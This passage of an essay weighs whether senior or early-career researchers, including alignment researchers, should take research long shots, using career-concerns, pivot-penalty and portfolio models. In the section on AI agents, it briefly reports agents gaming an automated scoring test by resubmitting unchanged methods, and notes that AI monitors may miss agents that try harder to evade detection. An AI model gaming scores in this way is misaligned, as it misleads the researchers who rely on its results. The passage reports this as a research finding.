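Senior professors also have less time for research. Myers and colleagues find that administrative work often jumps after tenure, and that this can explain much of the fall in research hours. They surveyed professors of different ages at one time, so differences between generations could also contribute to the fall. If administration takes half of a senior researcher's research time, s and g both halve and k stays the same. But successes on a risky direction arrive half as often, so λ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and her break-even belief rises from 9.7 to 13.0 percent.

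A senior researcher's annual output may also understate what she gives up by working on a risky project. Among the professors whose publication records Myers and colleagues could match, the correlation between output per year and output per research hour is 0.69. Some professors who publish little in a year have few hours for research but use them productively, and a risky project would take up those hours.

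### The cost of changing topic

A senior researcher is likely to have a comparative advantage in safe work if much of her skill applies only to her specialty. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measure how the impact of researchers' work changes when they move away from their previous research. For each paper, they compare the journals it cites with the journals its author cited in the previous three years, and calculate a pivot size between 0 and 1. Their data cover 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020.

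Papers closest to their authors' earlier work receive about 30 percent more citations than the average for their field and year, while those furthest from it receive about 55 percent fewer. Large pivots are also harder to publish. Among preprints posted between 2015 and 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest.

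On these figures, a paper on the most distant topics has about a third of the impact of one on familiar ground. If that proportion applied to a senior researcher who is three times as productive as a newcomer when working in her own specialty, she would be no more productive than the newcomer far outside it. With s = 3 and g = 5, her break-even belief would be 39 percent. This probably exaggerates the effect of changing topic, because she would improve as she learned the new one, and newcomers who change topic may lose impact too.

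Researchers who pivot may differ from those who don't, for example because their earlier work was going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore study researchers who had cited papers that journals later retracted, leaving out the people who wrote them. They compare these researchers with others who had similar publication records but had cited different papers from the same journal and year. The results support the pivot penalty, although a retraction may also damage work that relied on the retracted paper, whether or not the researcher changes topic.

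An anonymous evaluator of an earlier version of the paper raised other concerns in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), including the timing of rewards and the use of journals to represent topics. Hill and colleagues find a similar penalty whether they count citations over two, five or ten years, and the penalty remains when they replace the 40,225 journals with 154 broad research fields. The pattern therefore seems fairly robust, though even ten years could be too short to measure the impact of a risky project that founds a new field.

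The penalty supports the opportunity-cost argument only if it is larger for senior researchers than for newcomers. Hill and colleagues include only researchers with at least five publications, which leaves out most people at the very start of a career. Other evidence suggests that newcomers also face a substantial penalty. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds one at admission to PhD programs, before applicants have much expertise or reputation to lose. Students who start a PhD in a new discipline finish it less often than others do, and their publications and citations are no more likely to be outstanding. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, so here too a senior researcher's help makes a newcomer's move easier.

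Later in a career, changing topic may even become easier. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive tenth of scientists switch topics less often than scientists in general during the first twelve years of their careers, but more often after that. This doesn't show that switching is harmful early and helpful later, since a young scientist may switch because her first topic went badly. But it makes it hard to argue that only newcomers can move freely.

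The pivot penalty also concerns changing topics, which is different from taking research risks. James Allison's work on immunotherapy was risky, but it was within his own specialty, where his experience still counted. The opportunity-cost argument is therefore weaker when a senior researcher's risky project uses skills she already has than when it requires her to start again.

Sometimes safe work loses value. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine learning researchers through the rise of deep learning, the many-layered neural networks that displaced older statistical methods after 2012. Researchers who had been successful before, or who belonged to established teams, changed direction more slowly. Those who stayed closer to their earlier work published more papers, but after 2012, the further researchers moved from their earlier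 work, the more impact their new work had. Hill and colleagues find the reverse across science.

If a change like this halved the value of the senior researcher's safe work from 3 to 1.5, while a good risky direction was still worth 10, her break-even belief would fall from 15.5 to 7.0 percent. She might not notice that her work had lost value, because she would still publish about as many papers. In alignment, a senior researcher whose methods suit older AI systems could easily overestimate what she would lose by abandoning those methods.

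### When AI agents do safe research

AI systems could change the value of safe work much faster. The formula depends on how much a researcher's own time adds. If AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help, would do the same safe work without her, she gives up little by leaving it, however valuable the work is. If they can do it well only under her direction, she may give up more than before, because each hour of her time produces more.

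Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on work close to the safe end of alignment research. They chose ten known failures of AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests). For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five standard tests. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. A method didn't count if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

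For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the model on a further test they had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. The researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, excluding computing hardware, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's idea.

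This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck made it look better. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labor in which agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

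Chen and colleagues' other experiment is more relevant to opportunity cost. They started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so human guidance at the start had no detectable benefit on these problems. In an early test on a much larger model, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

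The 28 researchers averaged 2.5 years in the field, so most were probably early in their careers. The results are therefore better evidence that agents can replace a newcomer's safe work than that they can replace a senior researcher's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas. If agents halved the value of a newcomer's safe work from 1 to 0.5 and left g at 5, her break-even belief would fall from 4.8 to 2.2 percent. Cheap agents would then strengthen the case for newcomers to take long shots, although they might also leave them with fewer of the small, safe projects that beginners learn from.

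Agents do much worse when nobody can score their progress automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the original papers' authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

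The agents mostly failed at the decisions that matter in a long shot. They first tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were negative. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In Keller and colleagues' model, a researcher should give up once her belief falls below the break-even level, but these agents gave up because of evidence that was too weak to justify much change in belief. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human authors did, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

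Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work. But Kirgis and colleagues found similar failures when they repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They plan to test newer models, so these results describe what agents could do in mid-2026.

The agents' engineering skill could still help people who take long shots. Agents that doubled the pace of all of a senior researcher's work would double s, g and λ. With s and g starting at 3 and 10, k would stay the same, but her break-even belief would fall from 15.5 to 10.5 percent because successes would arrive sooner.

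### Freed for long shots, or needed as supervisors

If agents take over well-defined safe work without needing a senior researcher's help, their output is the same whether she chooses safe or risky work. It therefore doesn't affect her choice, just as her supervision didn't when it continued. If her own safe work now adds 1 a year instead of 3, and a good risky direction is still worth 10, her break-even belief falls from 15.5 to 4.5 percent. She should then spend much more of her time on long shots, which agents still do badly.

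Suppose instead that agents need her to choose problems, design tests and check results, and that directing them doubles the value of her safe work to 6. If a good risky direction is still worth 10, her break-even belief rises to 39 percent, so she should try a risky direction only if it is very promising. If agents also double the value of a good risky direction to 20, her break-even belief returns to 15.5 percent.

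The experiments by Chen and colleagues support the first possibility for failures that researchers already know how to measure. But somebody has to notice a new failure and build a test for it before agents can work on it. Agents also need monitoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. AI monitors checked for the cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

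Supervision may be worth much more for research that is harder to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents could produce convincing alignment research with critical errors that neither the agents nor people notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. People would then be wrongly confident that a new AI system was safe. This is a reason to keep senior researchers as supervisors only if experience helps them find such errors. If they miss the errors too, their time might be better spent finding new ways to check the work, which could itself be a risky project.

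*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) suggests that experienced researchers could be especially effective users of AI, because AI opens up more research directions and choosing among them takes judgment. This is a conjecture, whereas the paper's measurements show that research using AI tends to be more novel and to receive more citations.

So far, data on scientists' use of AI provide little evidence that it frees them to pursue riskier projects. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers a year as those who don't, and junior scientists who use it lead their first project after 7.3 years instead of 8.7. But papers that use AI cover a range of topics about 5 percent narrower than other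 papers do, and they concentrate on topics with plentiful data. The narrower range doesn't prove that the projects are safer, but it suggests that much of the extra capacity has gone into established problems.

Teams that use AI also have 31 percent fewer junior scientists and 11 percent fewer established ones, whom Hao and colleagues define as people who have already led a project. This fits the idea that AI replaces more of newcomers' work than of senior researchers' work. AI may not have caused these differences between users and non-users, because ambitious scientists may adopt it sooner, but the gap in output remains among scientists with similar early careers. Most of the papers used older machine learning methods, which can analyze data but can't run a project. An agent that does a junior colleague's work from start to finish could reduce the number of newcomers much further, leaving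 senior researchers with fewer people to mentor and more agents to check.

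## The case for senior researchers: they can afford to fail

The arguments for early risk-taking mostly assume that a researcher can go back to safe work after a failure. A newcomer on a two-year contract may have no job to go back to. Having thirty working years left gives her little reason to gamble if she might not spend them on research. On this view, risky projects should go to people who would keep their jobs after a failure, who are mostly senior.

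A small change to the simple bandit example shows how much security matters. As before, safe work yields 1 a year, a good risky direction yields 5, and one year of work reveals whether the direction is good. Suppose now that a failure ends the researcher's career with probability q, while safe work keeps her employed. With T years left, trying the direction beats safe work if the probability that it is good is above

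(T − (1 − q)(T − 1)) / (5T − (1 − q)(T − 1)).

| Years left | A failure never ends her career | 10% chance that it does | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.7% | 9.1% | 11.1% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 4.5% | 7.5% | 12.1% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 6.4% | 11.4% |

A researcher with thirty years left and a 7 percent chance of losing her career has the same break-even belief as a secure researcher with ten years left. If that chance is 50 percent, she should be more cautious than a secure colleague three years from retirement. The calculation assigns no value to what she does after leaving research, so it overstates the loss for someone who would find other useful work.

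### How evaluators infer ability from results

Economists explain why a failure costs newcomers more with the career-concerns model, which Bengt Holmström introduced in 1982. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, a set of lecture notes, goes through it step by step. A worker has an ability θ that nobody knows, including the worker herself. In each period, she chooses how hard to work, a, and produces

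y = θ + a + ε,

where ε is luck. Employers see what she produces but can't see her effort or her luck. They pay her what they expect her to produce next, so her pay depends on their opinion of her ability.

Employers can work out how much effort a person in her position would choose, and they subtract it from her output. What remains is ability plus luck. They average this with her earlier results and with their initial guess. If she already has n results, the next one moves their opinion by a fraction

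1 / (n + 1 + v)

of the gap between the result and what they expected. Here v is the variance of luck divided by the variance of ability among researchers. The fraction shrinks as the record grows, because each new result is a smaller part of the evidence.

This gives people a reason to work hardest when they are new. If v is 1, an extra unit of output in the first year raises pay by 1/2 in the second year, 1/3 in the third and 1/4 in the fourth. An extra unit in the eleventh year raises the next year's pay by only 1/12. Employers expect the early effort and allow for it when they judge ability, so a newcomer who slackened would look less able than she is.

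Holmström's model is about effort, but the same updating applies to failed projects. Suppose evaluators expect a typical project to be worth 5, whether it comes from a newcomer or from a senior researcher with ten earlier results. Each then tries a long shot that produces nothing. With v equal to 1, evaluators now expect 2.5 from the newcomer and 4.6 from the senior researcher. If keeping a research post requires an expected value of at least 4, the newcomer loses hers after one failure. The senior researcher could fail twice in a row and keep the post, and someone with twenty earlier results could fail five times in a row.

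Successes also change evaluators' opinions more when the record is short. If evaluators interpret results correctly, their opinion after a project is on average the same as before, so a long shot makes a newcomer's reputation more variable without lowering it on average. Career concerns therefore make newcomers cautious when they have a position to keep, but can make them bold when they are still trying to win one. Suppose a newcomer needs an expected value of 6 to get a permanent post. A safe project worth the usual 5 would leave her expected value unchanged, and she would need a result worth at least 7 to qualify, so a long shot may be her only chance.

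Evaluators also find it hard to interpret a failure if they don't know how difficult the project was. Suppose they think a newcomer is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong researchers succeed at 95 percent of safe projects and 15 percent of long shots, while weak ones succeed at 80 and 5 percent. If evaluators know that her failed project was a long shot, the chance that she is strong falls only from 50 to 47 percent, since nearly everyone fails at long shots. If they know only that the project failed, and assume that a tenth of all projects are long shots, the chance falls to 32 percent. For a senior researcher they already think is 95 percent likely to be strong, the same failure lowers the chance only to 90 percent. So a newcomer who can show that her project was difficult has much less reason to be cautious.

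A long record protects a researcher less when ability changes over time. Wolitzky notes that if ability drifts, employers never finish learning about it, so each new result keeps some weight. Suppose a researcher's ability changes between projects by a random amount whose standard deviation is a quarter that of luck. The weight on a new result then never falls below about 22 percent. A single failure would lower the senior researcher's expected value from 5 to 3.9, just under the level she needs to keep her post, however long her record. In a field such as machine learning, where methods change quickly, evaluators might reasonably discount work from ten years ago, and seniority would then protect researchers less after a failure.

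### Why scientists don't forgive failure

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) gives a reason why scientists hold failed long shots against each other, even if long shots are worth encouraging. In the paper's model, the scientific community decides how to reward its members with jobs, money and prestige. Each researcher chooses how hard to work and how risky a project to pursue, and dislikes effort but doesn't mind risk. The community sees only the result, so it can't tell whether a researcher with nothing to publish took a risk that failed or didn't work hard.

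If the community paid everyone the same, nobody would have a reason to work. It therefore pays more to people who publish, which penalizes those who fail and discourages risk. The community could encourage risk again by paying much more for major discoveries, but researchers dislike risking their livelihoods. They prefer a compromise in which rewards are more equal and research is more cautious than would be best for science.

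In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, a researcher who works at full effort on a project of riskiness r has a 1 − r chance of publishing, and a published result is worth r on average. The expected value of her work is therefore r(1 − r), which peaks at r = 0.5. If the community rewarded every publication equally, she would choose r = 0, which guarantees a publication but gives it no value. If it rewarded publications in proportion to their value, she would choose r = 1/3, because her satisfaction rises only with the square root of her reward. The reward system that researchers collectively prefer leads them to reduce both risk and effort. It produces an expected value of 0.203 per researcher, compared with a maximum of 0.25.

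This loss disappears if the community can see how hard people work. It can then give everyone who makes the effort the same reward, whatever they produce, so nobody has a reason to avoid risk, even if the community can't see which projects are risky. Gross and Bergstrom prove that hidden effort reduces risk-taking when effort affects only the chance of publishing. When effort also affects a publication's value, they have an example with the same result but no proof.

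This model has no career stages, because all its scientists are identical and each attempts one project. Its logic still suggests two advantages of seniority. Someone who has worked productively for twenty years is less likely to be suspected of idleness after a failure, and a researcher with tenure keeps her salary whatever evaluators think. But by the same logic, guaranteed pay weakens the incentive to work. *Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists both lower output and riskier research among the possible effects of tenure.

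Considering only a single project leaves out some ways researchers protect themselves. Over several years, a newcomer can combine a risky project with safe work, or rescue something publishable from a failure. But over a longer career, researchers are also evaluated again. Gross and Bergstrom observe that funders of risky research often ask applicants what their previous grants produced, which discourages the risks the funders want to support. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, find that penalties for risk-taking are sharper for new investigators.

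Gross and Bergstrom consider individuals and small teams whose careers depend on a scattered community that reads their CVs. A newcomer may be safer with a manager who sees her work every day. The leader of a small alignment team can tell whether a failed project was a serious attempt, and can keep the person who made it. That helps less if the newcomer has to apply elsewhere, because the next employer may notice only that she has no paper.

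### Bold newcomers and cautious veterans

Another model of reputation predicts the opposite pattern. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study a manager who makes investment decisions on a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first, he exaggerates his own information. Eventually he becomes too conservative, unwilling to change his investments when new information arrives. This result holds whether rewards favor safe or variable reputations, a distinction that mattered so much for the newcomer seeking a permanent post.

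Assuming that observers judge the manager by his decisions reverses the prediction. In Holmström's model, they judge a worker by what she produces. A manager who learns quickly has good reason to act strongly on what he has learned, so a bold decision suggests ability before anyone knows how it will turn out. A large change of course later would suggest that his earlier information was poor, so he has a reason to stay with his old choices.

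Researchers aren't always bolder when evaluators can see their decisions. Wolitzky summarizes a 1990 model by Scharfstein and Stein in which financial advisers who want to look smart avoid recommending an unpopular asset, even when their own information favors it. Researchers can face a similar problem. Suppose evaluators think there is an 80 percent chance that an established direction is better than a new one. Able researchers always recognize the better direction, and others do so 60 percent of the time. If they all follow their own judgment, 20 percent of able researchers and 44 percent of the others choose the new direction. Evaluators who see a newcomer choose it therefore lower their estimate of the chance that she is able from 50 to 31 percent. For an established researcher, the estimate falls only from 95 to 90 percent, so the newcomer again has more reason to be cautious.

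The two models differ mainly in whether evaluators expect able people to depart from the common view more or less often than others do. In a settled field, most departures are probably mistakes, and a newcomer who makes one looks naive. In a young field, where nobody trusts the common view very much, an original proposal may be the best available sign of talent.

Scientists resemble Prendergast and Stole's managers in some ways. Colleagues can see which topic a researcher chooses, and a grant panel judges her plans before she has results. In alignment, where a theory may take years to test, a newcomer could gain a reputation from an ambitious proposal long before anyone finds out whether it works. But a hiring committee usually sees a list of publications, which is closer to what Holmström's employers see. So the incentive to look bold is probably strongest before the first results are due,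 and fades as evaluators begin to expect papers.

Boldness in this model means reacting strongly to new information, which is different from taking research risks. It could lead a young researcher to drop a long shot after one discouraging experiment. A senior researcher who refuses to change course might be persisting with a long shot that she should have abandoned. The model could explain why the successful machine learning researchers whom Bao and colleagues followed were slow to change direction, although those researchers also had more valuable skills to lose.

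### Paying for late success

Employers can change these incentives by choosing when to reward success. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) summarizes Manso's model, in which a worker can use a known method or explore a new one, and what she learns early affects what she does later. In this model, the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate failure at the start and reward success in the long run.

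For example, suppose a known method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 30 percent chance of succeeding in the first period. If it succeeds, it will work 80 percent of the time from then on. If it fails, the researcher returns to the known method. Over two periods, the known method brings 1 success on average and the new one 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.89, so a researcher who earns the same for each success won't try the new method. If only second-period successes count, she will try it, because it brings 0.59 successes and the known method 0.5. If she loses her job after a first-period failure, the new method brings 0.54 successes over the two periods and the known one 0.75. Over four periods with no dismissals, trying the new method brings 2.07 successes against 2, so it is worthwhile for a funder that can wait.

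Rewarding late success also reduces the conflict between effort and risk that Gross and Bergstrom describe. A researcher who idles in the first period learns nothing, so her chance of a second-period success stays at 0.5. She therefore has a reason to work even though nobody will punish her for an early failure. In Manso's model, a funder also does better if it can promise to keep people who start badly, even if dismissing them would later look efficient. Prompt feedback helps too, because it saves researchers from spending time on fruitless ideas.

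Azoulay and colleagues tested these ideas by comparing scientists with two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder of biomedical research, appoints investigators for about five years and typically renews them at least once. It lets them change projects freely and asks for only their five best papers at renewal. Investigators who lose their appointments get two more years of funding while they look for other support. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure.

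The first Hughes review was more lenient in practice than the second. About 15 percent of investigators lost their appointments at the first, and 28 percent of the remainder at the second. Achievements during the previous term improved the chance of renewal only at the second review.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mainly on NIH grants. They dropped 4 investigators and 45 prize winners who had no good match in the other group. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes investigators, and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

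By this measure, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent and the number in the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. Investigators also moved to newer topics and repeated fewer of their earlier ones. The two groups published at about the same rate for three years after the appointments. The gap opened only after four or five years, by which time an NIH grant could easily have ended.

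Azoulay and colleagues also counted flops, meaning papers cited less than anything the scientist had published before the appointment, and found 35 percent more of them among Hughes investigators. They take this as evidence of riskier research, since choosing talented people shouldn't by itself produce more flops. But investigators published more papers of every kind. If the total rose by 39 percent, a 35 percent increase in flops would leave their share about the same. This comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different methods, but the evidence for more major successes is stronger than the evidence for more failures. Neither count includes projects that produced no paper.

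The study's main weakness is that the Institute chose its investigators. Their output was already rising just before their appointments, and the selection panels may have recognized people who were about to try something new. Matching on past publications can't rule that out. Hughes investigators also had generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists with NIH funding. More money could explain part of the difference in output, though it explains the change of topics less easily.

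The two groups had the same average career age, so neither experience nor years left can explain the difference between them. That supports the view that security matters in its own right. But it doesn't show that senior researchers should be the ones to take long shots, because most of the Hughes investigators were close to their tenure decisions and had many working years ahead. A funder that wants more long shots could give security to promising newcomers instead of waiting for them to become senior.

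### Longer grants and tenure

A longer grant may not be enough to make a newcomer secure. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 professors at US universities to imagine receiving a grant, with its amount ($100,000 to $2 million) and duration (two to ten years) set at random. Each professor picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would allow. The list included riskier projects, faster work and larger versions of current projects. Because the professors didn't choose their grants, the design avoids the selection problem in the Hughes study.

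On average, grant length had no detectable effect on whether professors chose riskier projects. In an analysis that separates tenured from untenured professors, however, doubling the length raised the share choosing riskier projects by about 3 percentage points among the tenured and lowered it by almost 4 points among the untenured. Tenure status was the best predictor of how a professor would respond, and age isn't among the predictors that Myers and Tham report. With an average grant, 59 percent of tenured professors chose riskier projects, compared with 47 percent of untenured professors.

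Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors face evaluations too soon for a longer grant to matter. Those on the tenure track had about two and a half years left on average before their tenure decision, and contracts off the tenure track lasted about as long, so even a ten-year grant wouldn't protect them from losing their job in the third year. In the Hughes program, by contrast, most investigators were already strong candidates for tenure, so long funding and a secure job probably reinforced each other.

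A group leader at the Cambridge Stem Cell Institute describes the same problem in *Scientists can't take risks until they are in their 40s*, an opinion piece in University Affairs. His university guarantees him nothing beyond his grants, which typically last four or five years. He combines safe projects with a risky one, which he writes he could justify only because he had a second grant and two extra years. This is one person's account, but it shows how a newcomer can get some security without tenure.

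The survey measures what professors say they would do, and tenure wasn't randomly assigned. Tenured professors also have better reputations and more resources, and either could make them more willing to take risks. Lengthening a grant by 30 percent and cutting its value by 15 percent, roughly what one NIH program did, would change the share of professors choosing any given strategy by only about 1 percentage point. In a second experiment, professors would give up only about $57,000 of an average grant of about $780,000 to have the money for another year. If short grants were the main thing preventing them from taking risks, they would probably give up more for the extra year.

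### Whether experience improves the choice of long shots

Security makes senior researchers more willing to take long shots, but not better at choosing them. A separate and potentially stronger argument is that experience improves their choices. Someone who has seen many projects succeed and fail may recognize which unlikely ideas deserve years of work.

Suppose 10 percent of possible directions are good. A newcomer favors 60 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones, so a direction she favors has an 18 percent chance of being good. A senior researcher favors 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones, so a direction she favors has a 47 percent chance of being good. Both figures are well above the earlier break-even beliefs of 4.8 and 9.7 percent, so both researchers should pursue the directions they favor.

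But the senior researcher gains more than the newcomer. With the same baseline numbers, choosing her favorite direction over safe work gains her the equivalent of 9.4 years of safe work, after discounting and allowing for retirement. The newcomer gains 7.2 years, even though she has about four times as long to use her direction. If the senior researcher's judgment were only as good as the newcomer's, she would gain just 1.2 years. For her better judgment to make up for her shorter career, her favorite directions need about a 40 percent chance of being good, more than twice the newcomer's rate.

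The evidence that experience improves judgment this much is weak. Olah's observation that a researcher finds out only a few times a year whether she chooses problems well implies that judgment takes a long time to develop. At three lessons a year, she would have six after two years and sixty after twenty. Nanda's warning about overconfident novices also suggests this. Both are impressions from experienced researchers, who may overrate experience. Myers and Tham's survey measures willingness to take risks, not which projects would have succeeded. The two groups in the Hughes comparison had equal experience, so comparing them can't show whether experience improves judgment.

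Experienced scientists also seriously misjudge long shots. Azoulay and colleagues tell the story of Mario Capecchi, who applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought that the third, a method of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and strongly advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method was feasible, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. The story shows that expert judgment can fail on the kind of project where it would be most valuable, but it can't show how often such reviewers are wrong, because people retell it only because it ended well.

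Experience may also mislead researchers when a field changes. Established researchers may have found deep learning less promising because they knew the older methods well, and senior researchers' judgment about long shots in alignment could become less useful in the same way.

If senior researchers do choose better research directions, the reason may be selection rather than experience. Researchers who repeatedly chose bad directions are more likely to have left the field, so those who remain would look better on average even if nobody had learned anything. A funder deciding whom to support today could still rely on their judgment, but a newcomer would have less reason to postpone risky projects, because another twenty years in the field might not improve her judgment.

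## Whether a long career makes failure recoverable

Economists studying savings, who have examined the question most closely, find that a long horizon alone doesn't justify taking more risk. Financial planners say it does because the young have time to recover from failure, and people commonly give the same reason for taking risks early in a career. The extra time helps people whose later earnings don't depend on how the gamble turns out, but many early-career researchers aren't in that position.

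### Repeated gambles

Samuelson (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection by Dynamic Stochastic Programming*, studied how an investor should divide her wealth between a safe asset and a risky one over many years. In the standard case, risky returns in different years are independent and the investor has constant relative risk aversion, so she feels the same about risking a tenth of her wealth whether she is rich or poor. The best share of wealth to risk is then the same with one year left as with forty. Merton studied the same problem in a companion paper, using a model in which returns arrive continuously. According to the Economist's column *Robert Merton and the effect of time on portfolio choice* (2019), the folk wisdom of the time was that young people should hold riskier portfolios because stocks become safer as time passes.

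A gamble from Morningstar's *Do equities improve with age?* can be used to show the result. Each year, it either adds a third to the money staked or takes away a quarter, with equal probability. Suppose an investor has 100 and values wealth by its logarithm, which is one case of constant relative risk aversion. If she stakes a share s, a good year multiplies her wealth by 1 + s/3 and a bad year by 1 − s/4. With one year left, she maximizes

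½ ln(1 + s/3) + ½ ln(1 − s/4),

and the best share is one half. With two years left, her final wealth is 100 times the first year's factor times the second year's. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, her expected utility splits into a term that depends only on the first year's share and a term that depends only on the second year's. Both have the form above, so she should stake half her wealth in each year, whatever happened in the first.

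After one year, she has either 117 or 88. After two, she has 136, 102, 102 or 77, each with the same probability. The second year lowers her chance of ending with less than 100 from 50 to 25 percent, but raises her worst possible loss from about 12 to 23. The lower chance of a loss is probably why people think time makes a gamble safer. The extra year gives an investor with these preferences no reason to stake a larger or smaller share.

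The same holds for more cautious investors. Toda (2017), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Programming*, writes the value of consuming c as c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), where a higher γ means more risk aversion and γ = 1 corresponds to the logarithm. The best share to put in the risky asset is then approximately its average return minus the safe asset's return, divided by γ times the variance of the risky return (*Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)*). This rule doesn't include the number of years left. For this gamble, it gives a share of about a half when γ is 1 and a quarter when γ is 2.

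Samuelson's result depends on its assumptions. If good years tended to follow bad ones, waiting would reduce the risk. Under other attitudes to risk, a longer horizon can justify holding either more or less of the risky asset. The investor also knows the odds from the start, so she learns nothing from a bad year. A researcher who tries a new direction does learn something, and the option value of learning grows with the years she has left. That is a good reason to take risks early, but it comes from having longer to use a success, and a researcher who loses her job after a failure loses that benefit.

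### Future earnings: a cushion or a stake

An investor's horizon can affect how much risk to take once earnings from work are included. In *Labor Supply Flexibility and Portfolio Choice in a Life-Cycle Model*, Bodie, Merton and Samuelson (1992) let the investor choose how much to work and when to retire. (This Samuelson is William, not Paul.) An investor who can work more or retire later if her investments do badly can take more risk at the start. Young people have more working years in which to adjust, which may explain why they take greater investment risks than the old.

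Safe future earnings cushion losses even if the earnings are fixed. Suppose a young and an older investor each have savings of 100 and face the gamble above. The young investor's future earnings are worth 300 today, and the older one's are worth 20. Each wants half of her total wealth, including future earnings, at risk. If their earnings are safe, the young investor wants to risk 200 and therefore stakes all her savings, while the older one stakes 60. If their earnings rise and fall exactly with the gamble, the older investor stakes more. The young investor already has 300 at risk, which exceeds the 200 she wants, so she should keep all her savings safe. The older investor has only 20 at risk and should stake 40 of her savings.

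*Why Should Older People Invest Less in Stocks Than Younger People?* (Jagannathan and Kocherlakota, 1996) rejects the argument that people should hold fewer stocks with age because stocks are less risky over a long horizon. It accepts the argument that young people can take more risk because they have more future labor income with which to recover from losses, but only if that income is largely uncorrelated with stock returns. People whose income is highly correlated with stock returns should shift their savings towards stocks as they get older.

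Later research output can cushion a failure in the same way. A researcher who cares only about her average output breaks even on the long shot worth 8 if she gives it a 12.5 percent chance of success. If she instead values the logarithm of her output over the rest of her career, and will do safe work after this project whatever happens, she needs a chance of about 15 percent with thirty years left, 20 percent with ten and 32 percent with four. A failed project is a smaller part of a longer career, so with many years left she can choose almost as if she didn't mind risk.

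But a senior researcher may also count the work she has already done. If she has finished ten safe projects and has time for five more, her total without the long shot is 15. A newcomer with thirty years left has the same total, so both need the same 15 percent chance of success. The senior researcher's finished work is also more secure than the newcomer's future projects, since no later failure can remove it.

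A scientist's job mainly determines whether her future earnings cushion a failed project or are at risk from it. A tenured professor keeps her salary if a project fails. A postdoc who needs results to get her next post could lose future earnings as well, so she is closer to the investor whose wages follow the stock market. Having thirty years of expected work ahead then increases what she could lose.

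After a failure, a researcher's income may still be fairly safe if she has skills that other employers want. But a job outside research wouldn't replace the research she would have done. The same failure can therefore be easy to recover from if she mainly wants a comfortable income, but a serious loss if she mainly wants to contribute to her field.

### When failure can end a research career

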